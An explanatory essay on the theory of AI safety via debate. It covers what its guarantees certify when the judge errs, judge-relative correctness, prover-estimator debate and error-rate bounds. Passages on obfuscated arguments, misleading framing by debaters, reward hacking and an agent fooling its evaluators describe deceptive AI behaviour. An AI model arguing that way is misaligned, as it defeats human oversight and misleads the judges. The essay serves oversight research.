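# What guarantees about AI debate certify when the judge can be wrong

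## The debate game, its judge and the form of its guarantees

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who is either a person or a model that imitates one, and the judge's verdict determines the reward used to train both systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since proved theorems about it, most of which show that if the debaters play the game well, their answers are correct. These theorems use terms from game theory and from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

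An AI system can learn some tasks, such as classifying an image, by imitating a person. For tasks that a person can't perform but can judge on sight, it can learn from rewards instead; Irving and colleagues mention a robot doing a backflip. But on harder tasks, an answer and its explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, and training then rewards whatever looks right. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one, and a reader of the paper could easily miss that it had done so. Debate rests on the assumption that a second system, about as capable as the first, can find the flaw and narrow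 the dispute until a person can settle it.

### A question, two debaters and a verdict

Two debaters, called Alice and Bob in the literature, see a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may agree. The debaters then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner. The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for instance to favour the debater who made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, and each debater trains to win as often as it can.

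Alice and Bob can both argue for the truth, because neither is assigned a false position to defend. The hope is that the winning policy for both is to tell the truth and support it with the best available evidence. Once training has taught a system to open with answers that survive attack, its users can take the opening answer and skip the rest of the debate. Because judging takes a lot of human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. This all depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which they treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

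*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a disputed software change. One debater, the coder, submits a large pull request, a bundle of proposed edits to a code base. The other, the reviewer, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the value by tracing the function step by step on that input. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as the coder described. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version from the documented one. The judge can then look up the version without having read the pull request or needing to understand it.

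How much that lookup proves depends on which side it supports. If the reviewer is right, the coder's defence has failed at a specific point. If the coder is right, one objection has failed and the rest of the pull request remains unexamined, so the win is evidence for the whole change only if the reviewer chose the most damaging objection. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were best, because each side has tried its best replies. The strength of the evidence from a debate therefore depends on how well the debaters play.

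### Equilibrium and the play gap

Game theorists define playing well in terms of equilibrium. A strategy is a complete plan for what to state in every possible situation. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither debater could raise its expected reward by switching strategies while its opponent's stays fixed. Practical training runs don't reach an exact equilibrium. In an approximate equilibrium, each debater could still gain by switching, but by at most a small amount α, called the play gap. When α = 0, the equilibrium is exact. The play gap measures forgone reward, and the judge determines the reward, so we can't infer the number of wrong answers from α alone. Irving and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2018. They hoped that debaters close to equilibrium would still try to be honest and would only occasionally miss an argument, but they conceded that this hope was far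 from a solid argument.

Some theorems instead use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, fixes a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and then responds. In the approximate version, the follower's reply to any leader strategy must earn within α of the best possible reply. If u is the follower's reward, s its reply and s′ any alternative, then u(s) ≥ u(s′) − α. The leader's choice must likewise earn within α of the best it could get, given how the follower replies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need this version for prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which Alice breaks a claim into pieces and Bob assigns probabilities to them. They construct a good strategy for Bob through repeated play against Alice, which works only once Alice's strategy is fixed.

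Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in their own protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. They expect training to reach a dominant-strategy equilibrium more reliably than a Stackelberg one, since neither debater has to learn a reply tailored to a particular opponent.

Two more terms, from the theory of interactive proofs, describe what a protocol (the debate's rules and rewards) has to deliver. Completeness means that an honest debater with a correct claim can win, whatever the opponent tries. Soundness means that a debater with a false claim can be beaten. Neither is worth much alone, since a judge who accepted every claim would give perfect completeness and one who rejected every claim would give perfect soundness.

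Soundness guarantees also vary in strength. The prover-estimator result holds on average over a distribution of questions, so the dishonest debater may still do well on a small fraction of them. The protocol of Li and colleagues covers each question individually, but a false answer may have only a modest probability of losing in a single run, so the debate has to run many times before the chance that it escapes defeat becomes negligible.

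### Splitting a claim until it reaches the judge

The software dispute moved from a whole pull request to a function, then to a step in a trace, then to a version number. Recursive debate makes this narrowing a rule. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each, and everyone agrees in advance on how the answers combine. Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers in the area support it, so each subclaim concerns one paper. One debater (Bob in most protocols, Alice in prover-estimator debate) picks one subclaim to contest. That subclaim is split in the same way, and the process repeats until it reaches a leaf, which is a question small enough for the judge to answer directly.

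Debate can greatly reduce the number of questions the judge has to answer. If every claim splits into q subclaims and the splitting goes d levels deep, the full tree has q^d leaves, and one debate reaches one of them. With q = 10 and d = 6, the judge answers one question out of a million.

The theorems model the judge as a judgement oracle, written O, which is a black box that takes a small question and returns yes or no. They do not describe how the judge thinks or where the answers come from, and algorithms in the model can only put questions to O and use the replies. O's reply settles each leaf, and the agreed rules combine these answers up the tree to settle the original claim.

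### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues studied how hard a question a limited judge can settle in this way by replacing the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can decide the problems in the class P. If one debater may supply evidence x for H to check, H can also decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify even when they are hard to find. If Bob may answer with y, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, H accepts?", which include still harder problems. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question.

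The 2018 theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the right answer in a debate whose number of moves grows polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns, and the simulation of a deterministic physical process over exponentially many steps, provided that the description of its state stays small.

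Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large to check directly. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^n. The judge can quickly test any one number, but not all of them. Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and how many are in its lower half, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after n halvings a single number is left for the judge to test. The paper gives no figures, but for n = 100 the range holds about 10^30 numbers, and the debate needs only a hundred halvings and one primality test.

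*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. Suppose that a network of simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that gate against its two inputs. The judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, where s is the number of gates, so a network of about a million gates requires at most about 23 bits. The paper applies the same method to the judge's own computation and shows that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, it is enough for the judge to read a number of bits logarithmic in the length of the input.

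These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the judge is chosen to suit the problem. The proof of the 2018 theorem starts from the problem and picks an H that decides it correctly under optimal play, but a human judge is not made to fit the problem. The second is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and no real system could work that out for large n. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

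### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can also win because computing power is limited, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can show that she is wrong with the Miller–Rabin test, a fast procedure that exposes composite numbers without finding their factors. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these subclaims is false, but finding it would amount to factoring x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Bob has to guess, so he will almost certainly contest a true subclaim and lose. Alice does not know where the flaw is either, and does not need to. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular case would defeat a debate in practice, because the honest side could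 explain to the judge why one argument is so much easier to check than the other. They were worried instead by the debates they ran between people on physics questions. For every question they had been studying, it seemed possible to build a false argument of this kind that a judge could not tell from an honest one. They concluded that when the honest debater has bounded resources, people can trust essentially only those conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify.

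Later protocols start from this point. One approach makes the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, which is safe but loses the efficiency of following a single branch. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues keep the branching but require that an honest argument still hold when a few of its subclaims are slightly wrong.

### What good play would show

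*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that an argument for the safety of a debate-trained system needs at least two separate steps. One is to show that training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, and the other is to show that debaters close to equilibrium rarely make mistakes. The theorems about protocols bear on the second step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) stresses that training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. It constructs cases in which opposed debaters who begin without knowing how the judge decides never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

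The one experiment in the 2018 paper comes close to a case where the first step has succeeded. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. Both chose their moves by a search with full access to the judge, which stood in for near-optimal play. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Given random pixels, the same classifier had picked the right digit 59.4% of the time, but it was choosing among ten digits rather than the two named in a debate. The liar won on the other 11.1% of images, and better play would have changed few of those results, because the classifier was too easily led to classify digits as an 8 or a 9.

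If the debaters play well, to within some known α, what does a theorem about debate prove about their answers?

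## Finding what a guarantee counts as correct or near-optimal

In a theorem about debate, "correct" stands for an equation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write A(x) for Alice's opening answer to question x and L(x) for the right answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Their theorem about equilibrium establishes only that, under certain conditions and with a small enough play gap, A(x) = L(x) on all but a small fraction of questions. The value of this guarantee therefore depends on what L is. The paper defines L in its preliminaries, and the definition depends on the judge.

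### Following L(x) back to the judge

The definition uses a checking procedure, M. Formally M is an algorithm, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend it to represent a plan or a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as the guidelines a company gives its code reviewers. Wherever the instructions call for a judgement, M puts a small question to the oracle O and carries on with the reply. The notation M^O means the procedure M with O answering its questions. M^O takes a question x and a written argument y, and M^O(x, y) = 1 means that it accepts the argument. The right answer is then yes exactly when an acceptable argument exists:

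L(x) = 1 if and only if there is some y, of limited length, with M^O(x, y) = 1.

The paper also requires the same kind of procedure for the answer "no", so that every question has a checkable argument for either "yes" or "no".

In the dispute over the pull request, x is whether the code is correct. The argument y might be complete documentation of how and why every function works, and M might be the instruction to ask the judge O whether each line of it holds. L(x) = 1 means that some such documentation would pass the whole inspection with this judge answering. Nobody carries out the inspection, because it would take far too long. The theorem is that a well-played debate gives the answer the inspection would have given.

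Code that passes will work if O answers accurately and M's instructions are thorough, but the theorem assumes neither, so it doesn't guarantee working code. The paper's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sometimes call O the "ground-truth oracle", and they say that Alice can't distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth. In those passages "truth" means the answers that M and O determine together, and O is the same oracle they introduced a few pages earlier as human judgement.

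Li and colleagues build the right answer up from the bottom of the argument tree. At each branching point, the right answer is whatever the agreed rule gives when applied to the right answers of the subclaims. At a leaf u, the paper has L(x_u) = O(q_u), where L(x_u) is the right answer for the subclaim x_u and O(q_u) is the judge's reply to the question q_u. If this equation defines L, the judge cannot be wrong about a leaf, because the right answer there is whatever the judge replies. If L instead means the truth, the equation assumes that the judge never errs at a leaf, and the theorem does not apply to any judge who does. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but a reader who can't vouch for the judge at every leaf can rely only on the first, in which correctness is relative to the judge's replies.

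M can be wrong even when O is right. Take the example where a majority of published papers settles whether a statistical assumption is justified, and suppose the judge reads every paper correctly but most of them have copied the same mistake. Then L(x) = 1 even though the assumption is unjustified. Li and colleagues also require that people can easily verify that the rule for combining subclaims gives the right answer, so their framework relies on human judgement wherever a claim is split, as well as at the leaves.

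The order in which a theorem introduces the problem and the judge is a quick guide to what it counts as correct. The 2018 theorem of Irving and colleagues starts with a problem and then chooses a judge to fit it. The correct answer therefore doesn't depend on the judge, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable judge exists. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues start with an oracle, which could represent anyone, and cover problems whose answers depend on it. These theorems can apply to an actual person, whose answers then help determine what counts as correct.

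In an experiment, the standard for correctness is often in the judge's instructions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward instead of a person. One of its judge prompts, written for mathematics problems, awards the debate to Alice if her original answer is correct. It also instructs the judge to count a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, and leaves the judge to decide which results are advanced. A solution could therefore reach the right number using a real theorem and still count as incorrect. The rule is sensible because nobody in the debate can run a search, and Alice might cite theorems that don't exist. Alice's win rate under this prompt measures how often the judge, applying the rule, accepts her solutions. The share of her final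 answers that are right could be higher or lower than that rate.

### The substitution test

One can test whether a guarantee is judge-relative by replacing the oracle O with a different oracle, O′, throughout the theorem and its proof. If every step still follows, the theorem also holds for O′, so it can't depend on O being accurate. The only change is that the theorem now counts as right the answer M gives when O′ replies to its questions.

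The soundness proof of Li and colleagues passes this test. Suppose Alice's opening answer is false. Her answers to the subclaims can't all be right, because the agreed rule turns right answers to the subclaims into a right answer to the claim. Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that give him a certain minimum chance of picking a false one. The same reasoning applies at each level below, so with some probability the debate reaches a false leaf. There the judge's reply differs from Alice's answer, and she loses. The proof uses the oracle only in this last step, and the only fact it needs about O is that a false leaf is one where Alice disagrees with it, so the proof is the same with O′ in place of O.

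Suppose that O is a careful reviewer of the pull request, and O′ is a reviewer who accepts a library's official documentation as proof of how the library behaves, whichever version is running. The documentation describes a different version from the one in production, and the function really does return the wrong value. The right answer under O is that the code has a bug, but under O′ it is that the code is fine. The theorem is still mathematically valid when applied to O′. If its other conditions hold, completeness guarantees Alice a win when she claims the code is fine, and soundness gives Bob a way to beat her if she says it has a bug.

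Li and colleagues make a similar substitution for another purpose, to show that no protocol that can only question the judge can do much better than theirs. They take a single argument tree and two oracles that disagree about some of the leaf questions, so that the tree's conclusion is right under one oracle and wrong under the other. Suppose that the leaf questions all differ and that every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ to errors in its subclaims. Then for any checker who asks at most m questions, there is a second oracle that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d, where d is the depth of the tree. The paper gives no figures for this bound, but with ρ = 4 and d = 6, forty questions would change that chance by at most about one percentage point. A judge whose errors reverse the conclusion can therefore look almost exactly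 like an accurate judge to somebody who samples a few dozen answers.

The theorems are meant to hold even when one judge is substituted for another. In the classical theory of interactive proofs, one powerful prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, without an opponent. The proof of that result rewrites the problem in terms of polynomials and evaluates them at points that don't correspond to any question in the original problem. This can't be done when part of the computation consists of asking a person, because one would have to be able to "read the code" that implements human judgement, as Li and colleagues put it. They note that all earlier theory of debate has treated the judge as a black box, and they do the same. A proof that uses no facts about the judge applies to every judge, so it can't show that any particular judge is right. The difficulty would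 remain without debate, since *How to Avoid Debate* replaces the two competing debaters with a single prover but still verifies computations that consult an oracle, such as human judgement or an external database.

Substitution has a limit because the conditions of a theorem refer to O, so they may hold for one judge and fail for another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that each answer, yes or no, has an acceptable argument exactly when it is right. A judge who could be led to accept complete arguments for both answers would break this condition. Their completeness guarantee also requires that Alice can answer the questions in the tree correctly. Under a biased judge, that means she must know what the judge would say even where the judge is mistaken.

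The stability condition can also fail. Li and colleagues calculate a sensitivity of 4 for a claim that two-thirds of the papers support. Suppose an accurate judge would find that 66 of 99 papers support it, and a biased judge wrongly rejects 16 of those. The biased judge still counts a majority of 50, so the claim is true by either judge's standard. But one more change would reverse the result, which raises the sensitivity to 50 by the paper's definition. With the limit set at 4, Alice would lose for offering a fragile argument, even though her answer is correct. None of these conditions requires the judge to be accurate, and a judge with a consistent, predictable bias can satisfy them all.

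### From judge-relative value to true value

Many tasks call for a choice among actions, such as designs for an experiment or ways to repair a program, and there "correct" gives way to "near-optimal". Suppose Alice proposes an action a, Bob replies with a critique c, and the judge gives the action a score S(a, c) between 0 and 1. The judge-relative value of the action is its score after the most damaging critique:

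J(a) = the minimum of S(a, c) over all critiques c.

The true value V(a) is how good the action a actually is, on the same scale as J(a). A system that plays within α of the best picks an action â with J(â) ≥ max J − α. This inequality doesn't involve V, so near-optimality alone implies nothing about true value.

Connecting them requires an assumption about the judge. Suppose J and V never differ by more than δ on any available action, and let a\* be the action that is actually best. The derivation that follows is ordinary algebra, not a published theorem about debate.

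- V(â) ≥ J(â) − δ, because the judge overrates the chosen action by at most δ.
- J(â) ≥ J(a\*) − α, because the chosen action scores within α of the highest score, and a\* can't score above the highest.
- J(a\*) ≥ V(a\*) − δ, because the judge underrates the best action by at most δ.

Substituting the third line into the second, and the result into the first, gives

V(â) ≥ V(a\*) − (α + 2δ).

The judge's error counts twice because the judge can underrate the best action and overrate the one the system picks. Suppose the system may pick any action scored within α = 0.05 of the highest score, and the judge's scores can be off by up to δ = 0.1. The best action is worth 0.9, but the judge scores it at 0.8, the highest score any action gets. Another action is worth 0.65, but the judge scores it at 0.75, so the system may pick it. The loss in true value is then 0.25, exactly α + 2δ, so no smaller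 bound is possible without further assumptions.

Better training can reduce α but not δ. If α is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the system may fall short of the best action by up to 0.21, and perfect play would reduce that only to 0.20. If actions are scored from 0 to 1, the bound rules nothing out once δ reaches 0.5, because it is then at least 1 and no action can fall short by more than that.

A yes-or-no question is the special case with two actions, where the right answer is worth 1 and the wrong answer 0. If α + 2δ is less than 1, the system must pick the right answer. But if a false answer reliably persuades this judge even after the best critique, its judge-relative value is close to 1 while its true value is 0, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer rules out the wrong answer.

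### One overrated action out of a hundred

The bound requires the judge to err by at most δ on every available action, which is a severe condition. A small average error is much easier to estimate, but it can't replace this condition. Suppose a system can choose among 100 actions. Ninety-nine are worth 0.9, and the judge scores them correctly. The remaining action is worthless, but the judge gives it a score of 1. The judge's mean error over the 100 actions is 0.01, which would look excellent in an evaluation, even though the worthless action gets the highest score.

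With a play gap of zero, the system picks the action with the highest score, which is the worthless one. With a play gap of 0.1, every action counts as near-optimal, and if the system picks among them at random, the average true value of its choice is 99 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.891. Better play therefore lowers the expected value from 0.891 to zero. The looser play gap still isn't a safeguard, because it permits the worthless action, and the higher average depends entirely on the assumption that the choice is random.

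The mean error over all actions describes what happens to someone who ignores the judge's score when picking. But training pushes the system towards high scores, and an action can score highly either because it is good or because the judge overrates it. The mean becomes less informative as the number of actions grows. With 10,000 actions and one of them overrated in the same way, the mean error falls to 0.0001, and exact optimal play still picks the worthless action. The derivation above uses the judge's error only on the action the system picks and on the best action. If the judge doesn't overrate the first or underrate the second by much, errors on other actions do no harm. Evaluators who want an average that is informative about the outcome should therefore take it over the actions the trained system picks.

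J is the score after Bob's best critique, so the worthless action in the example has a flaw that no critique can make this judge see. The judge may well miss fewer flaws with debate than when looking at the proposal alone, and how many fewer depends on the judge and the questions. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning without debate. *Writeup*, an account of early research on debate, describes an agent in a 3D simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because of how that behaviour looked to its human evaluators.

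A near-optimal debater can also choose among actions that the judge scores equally. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict doesn't settle which true claims a debater presents or how it frames them. In the paper's example, a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so with evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked the judge to decide the cause. If the real cause was a design fault, the verdict is correct but the reader of the debate may still come away with a false belief. Even exact optimal play doesn't exclude this, because the misleading argument and a straightforward one both win. The α + 2δ bound covers this harm only if V includes what the reader comes to believe. In that case the judge has overrated the misleading argument, and δ must be large enough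 to allow for that. If V measures only whether the answer is right, the misleading argument has full value.

### The case for proving agreement with M

Debate theorists know that L is not the truth, but they work with it because they want debate for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. If there were an easy and reliable check, developers could reward the system for passing it and would not need a debate. Mathematicians can still prove that a protocol reproduces the result of a procedure, M, with a small fraction of the work. Whether M's result is good enough is a separate question, and people can bring other kinds of evidence to it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the purpose of the formal models in similarly modest terms, as a way to reason about protocol designs and gain confidence that they will produce the intended behaviour.

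Irving (2025), first author on the 2018 proposal, states this position most clearly in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He writes M(H) where the complexity papers write M^O. H is the human who answers the small questions, and M(H) is the result of working through the fully expanded argument tree, with H answering each of M's queries. Irving models H as returning a probability distribution over answers, since a person may answer the same question differently on different days. According to Irving, the theory assumes that running M in full would give a safe answer but take too many steps to be practical, so the protocol is needed only to skip steps.

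Irving includes in M the list of questions, the structure of the underlying debate, whether the procedure considers counterarguments, when it consults a human, and how the judges are trained. A developer can therefore improve M(H) by training judges better, without changing any theorem about the protocol.

In a later comment, Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the full computation, which follows every branch of the argument tree at exponential cost, is safe, along with every slightly perturbed version of it. The second is whether training by debate produces one of those versions. The perturbations matter because training never reaches exact equilibrium, so the trained system will at best approximate M(H). If a small departure from M(H) could be disastrous, a theorem that the system stays close to M(H) would not show that the system is safe.

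An advantage of this division is that the theorems, which hold even for a biased judge, also hold for a better one. If a rested team of specialists replaces a tired reviewer, the same proofs certify agreement with better answers. The oracle doesn't have to be a person, since Holland and colleagues allow it to represent search results, sensor readings or the output of other software. In the pull request dispute, the judge's last step was to look up a version number, and on such questions the judge-relative answer and the true answer will rarely differ.

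But under this division, the claim that M(H) is safe has to allow for everything that is wrong with H. If H's answers are noisy, M must query H often enough to overcome the noise. If H is systematically wrong about some kind of question, M must reach the answer through different questions. Irving calls this "a lot to ask of M" and suggests that in practice developers have a weaker procedure, one that would be safe if H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones.

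It is also hard to see what would count as evidence that M(H) is safe, when the reason for using M was that nobody could check the truth. Wei Dai raised a version of this objection in a comment on Irving's post, asking how an experiment could establish that H is rarely wrong when many of the questions people would want to ask H have no true answers to compare H's replies with. Irving replied that in some cases one can get more accurate answers by using larger teams, more expertise and more time, and then compare H's answers with those. This method is reasonable where extra effort brings people closer to the truth, but it won't reveal an error that the larger team shares with H.

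Researchers can measure the gap directly when they already know the answers, and it isn't always small. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after it, but they were still wrong on about two questions in five.

A developer can also make M easier to defend by narrowing the questions, as Buhl and colleagues do in their safety case sketch. They assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people will judge, and they limit the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development. They exclude questions involving value judgements, and expect people to have less systematic bias on those that remain.

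Irving, a co-author of the sketch, has given a reason to doubt that expectation. The research in the sketch's scenario includes alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Irving singles out automated safety research as a case of the biased-judge problem, because many organisations plan to use methods like debate for it and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". If the judges share that optimism, M(H) will sometimes approve a scheme that doesn't work, and a debate that reproduces M(H) perfectly will too.

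## Converting imperfect debater play into an error rate

Even with a perfect judge, a debate can give wrong answers because the debaters play imperfectly. Suppose for now that the judge always replies as the oracle O does. The output error rate e is then the share of questions on which the answer A(x) differs from L(x).

In 2018 Irving and colleagues could only hope that nearly optimal debaters would be nearly honest, but they thought it likely that somebody could define and analyse approximate play by adding randomness to their complexity models. Researchers have since proved theorems about two protocols that let us calculate an error rate in much the same way for both. Let c be the average reward Alice loses by answering a question wrongly instead of rightly. If her play gap, the reward she forgoes averaged over all questions, is at most α, she can be wrong on at most a share α/c of them.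 With α = 0.01 and c = 0.5, that is 2% of questions. With the same α and c = 0.01, she could be wrong every time. In both protocols c shrinks exponentially as the debate gets deeper, so even a very small play gap may not guarantee any limit on the error rate.

### The rules of prover-estimator debate

In the ordinary form of recursive debate, Bob has to find a false subclaim, and obfuscation can make that impossible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give him an easier job. He only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, who made the argument, decides which subclaim to pursue. A debate of depth d goes like this:

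1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives a small opening payment.
3. Alice declares Bob's estimate for the current claim too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
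5. A second draw picks one of those combinations, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice declared the estimate too low, she receives the verdict minus the estimate, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she declared it too high, she receives the negative of that amount, and if she declared it about right, she receives nothing.
6. Alice picks a subclaim. It becomes the current claim, Bob's probability for it becomes the current estimate, and the debaters return to step 3.
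7. In the last round the judge answers the current claim, and that answer replaces the verdict in step 5.

Alice therefore earns money by catching Bob contradicting his own earlier estimate or, at the end, the judge. Bob loses whatever she gains. Each round's stake is ρ times the previous round's, reaching 1 in the last round. The opening payment is the smallest amount, 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the opening payment is 1/256 and the stakes that follow are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

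The number ρ measures stability. A step in the argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε. For a majority vote that two-thirds of the papers support, ρ = 4. In an earlier preprint, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras defined stability through conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others), which made their main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version, which adds three authors who found and fixed the error, uses each subclaim's probability by itself.

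### What lying costs each debater

The paper does not work out payoffs for the majority-vote example, but they follow from the rules. Suppose two-thirds of the papers support an assumption, Alice truthfully claims that most do, and d = 1. The opening payment is 1/16, and the stakes are 1/4 and then 1. If Bob honestly gives the claim a probability of 1, Alice collects 1/16 and can gain nothing more as long as Bob stays honest.

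If Bob lies and gives it a probability of 0, Alice misses the opening payment, declares his estimate too low and lists the papers. If Bob then tells the truth about the papers, the vote comes out true and Alice receives 1/4 × (1 − 0) = 1/4. If he instead sticks to his story and chooses probabilities under which the vote always fails, stability implies that he is wrong by at least 1/4 about some paper. Alice picks that paper, the judge reads it, and she receives at least 1 × 1/4 = 1/4. Mixing the two approaches doesn't help Bob, because whatever he saves in one round he loses in the next, where the stake is four times as large. He therefore loses at least 1/4 by lying, compared with 1/16 by being honest.

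Now suppose Alice's claim is false. She offers ten subclaims that would together prove it. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows from a quick test that the claim is false, as in the factoring example, so he gives it a probability of 0. He then declares that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. His declaration agrees with his first estimate, so Alice can't catch him in a contradiction. Suppose she picks a subclaim and says 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the false subclaim.

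In less tidy cases, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the right answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. They then look for a test Alice could run to distinguish Bob's probabilities from the right answers, correct the probabilities so that the test no longer works, and repeat. They show that the corrections must end after a limited number of steps, so Bob's strategy is not enormously more complex than Alice's. But nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires right answers that would take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training has to find it some other way.

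A strategy that is "not enormously more complex" can still be very large. The paper bounds the size of Bob's strategy by a constant times q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question, q is the number of subclaims at each split and η is the small amount of reward that Bob still concedes. With q = 10, d = 3 and η = 0.00004, the expression is about 6 × 10^19 times n. This is an upper bound, so a trained Bob may need a far smaller strategy. But it is a reason to keep q small, and it is far too large to be useful for a vote over 99 papers.

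Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same set of heuristics, which in practice corresponds to using the same or similar models. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects there to be arguments that she can navigate but Bob can't defend against.

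### From the payoffs to an error rate

Theorem 6.1 of the paper gives two bounds on Alice's payoff. Below, K stands for ρ^(d+1), so the opening payment is 1/K.

Completeness requires that Alice can answer every question in the argument tree correctly, which the paper calls provability, and that every step in the tree is ρ-stable. If each condition fails on at most a share γ of questions, Alice has a strategy that earns an expected payoff of at least 1/K against any Bob on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions. Soundness needs neither condition. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to (1 − e)/K + η, where e is her error rate. This limit is about 1/K if she is always right and about zero if she is always wrong. The payoff c that she loses by answering wrongly is therefore 1/K.

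The short derivation below gives an error rate using only these two bounds and the definition of approximate equilibrium. It excludes the questions on which a condition fails.

- Some Bob would limit Alice to (1 − e)/K + η. The trained Bob is within α of his best reply, so she averages at most (1 − e)/K + η + α.
- Honesty would earn Alice at least 1/K. The trained Alice is within α of her best strategy, so she averages at least 1/K − α.
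- Both can be true only if e ≤ K(2α + η).

The play gap counts twice because each debater may fall short by α. Provability or stability can fail on a total share 2γ of questions. On those questions, an honest Alice could lose about 1, the whole stake of the last round. These failures add about 2γK to the bound.

The paper's Theorem 6.2 is this calculation with particular values. Let τ be a small tolerance (the paper reuses the letter ε for it). If α is below τ/K, and η and γ are each τ/K, then Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5τ of questions correctly. The play gaps contribute two of the five τs, η contributes one, and the failed conditions contribute two.

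For an error rate below 5%, τ is 0.01. With ρ = 4 and depth d = 1, K is 16 and α must be below 0.000625. At depth 3, K is 256 and α must be below 0.000039. Both limits are on a scale where payoffs run from about −1 to 1. A play gap of 0.002 would leave the bound on the error rate above 100%, and even a 50% error rate is no better than tossing a coin.

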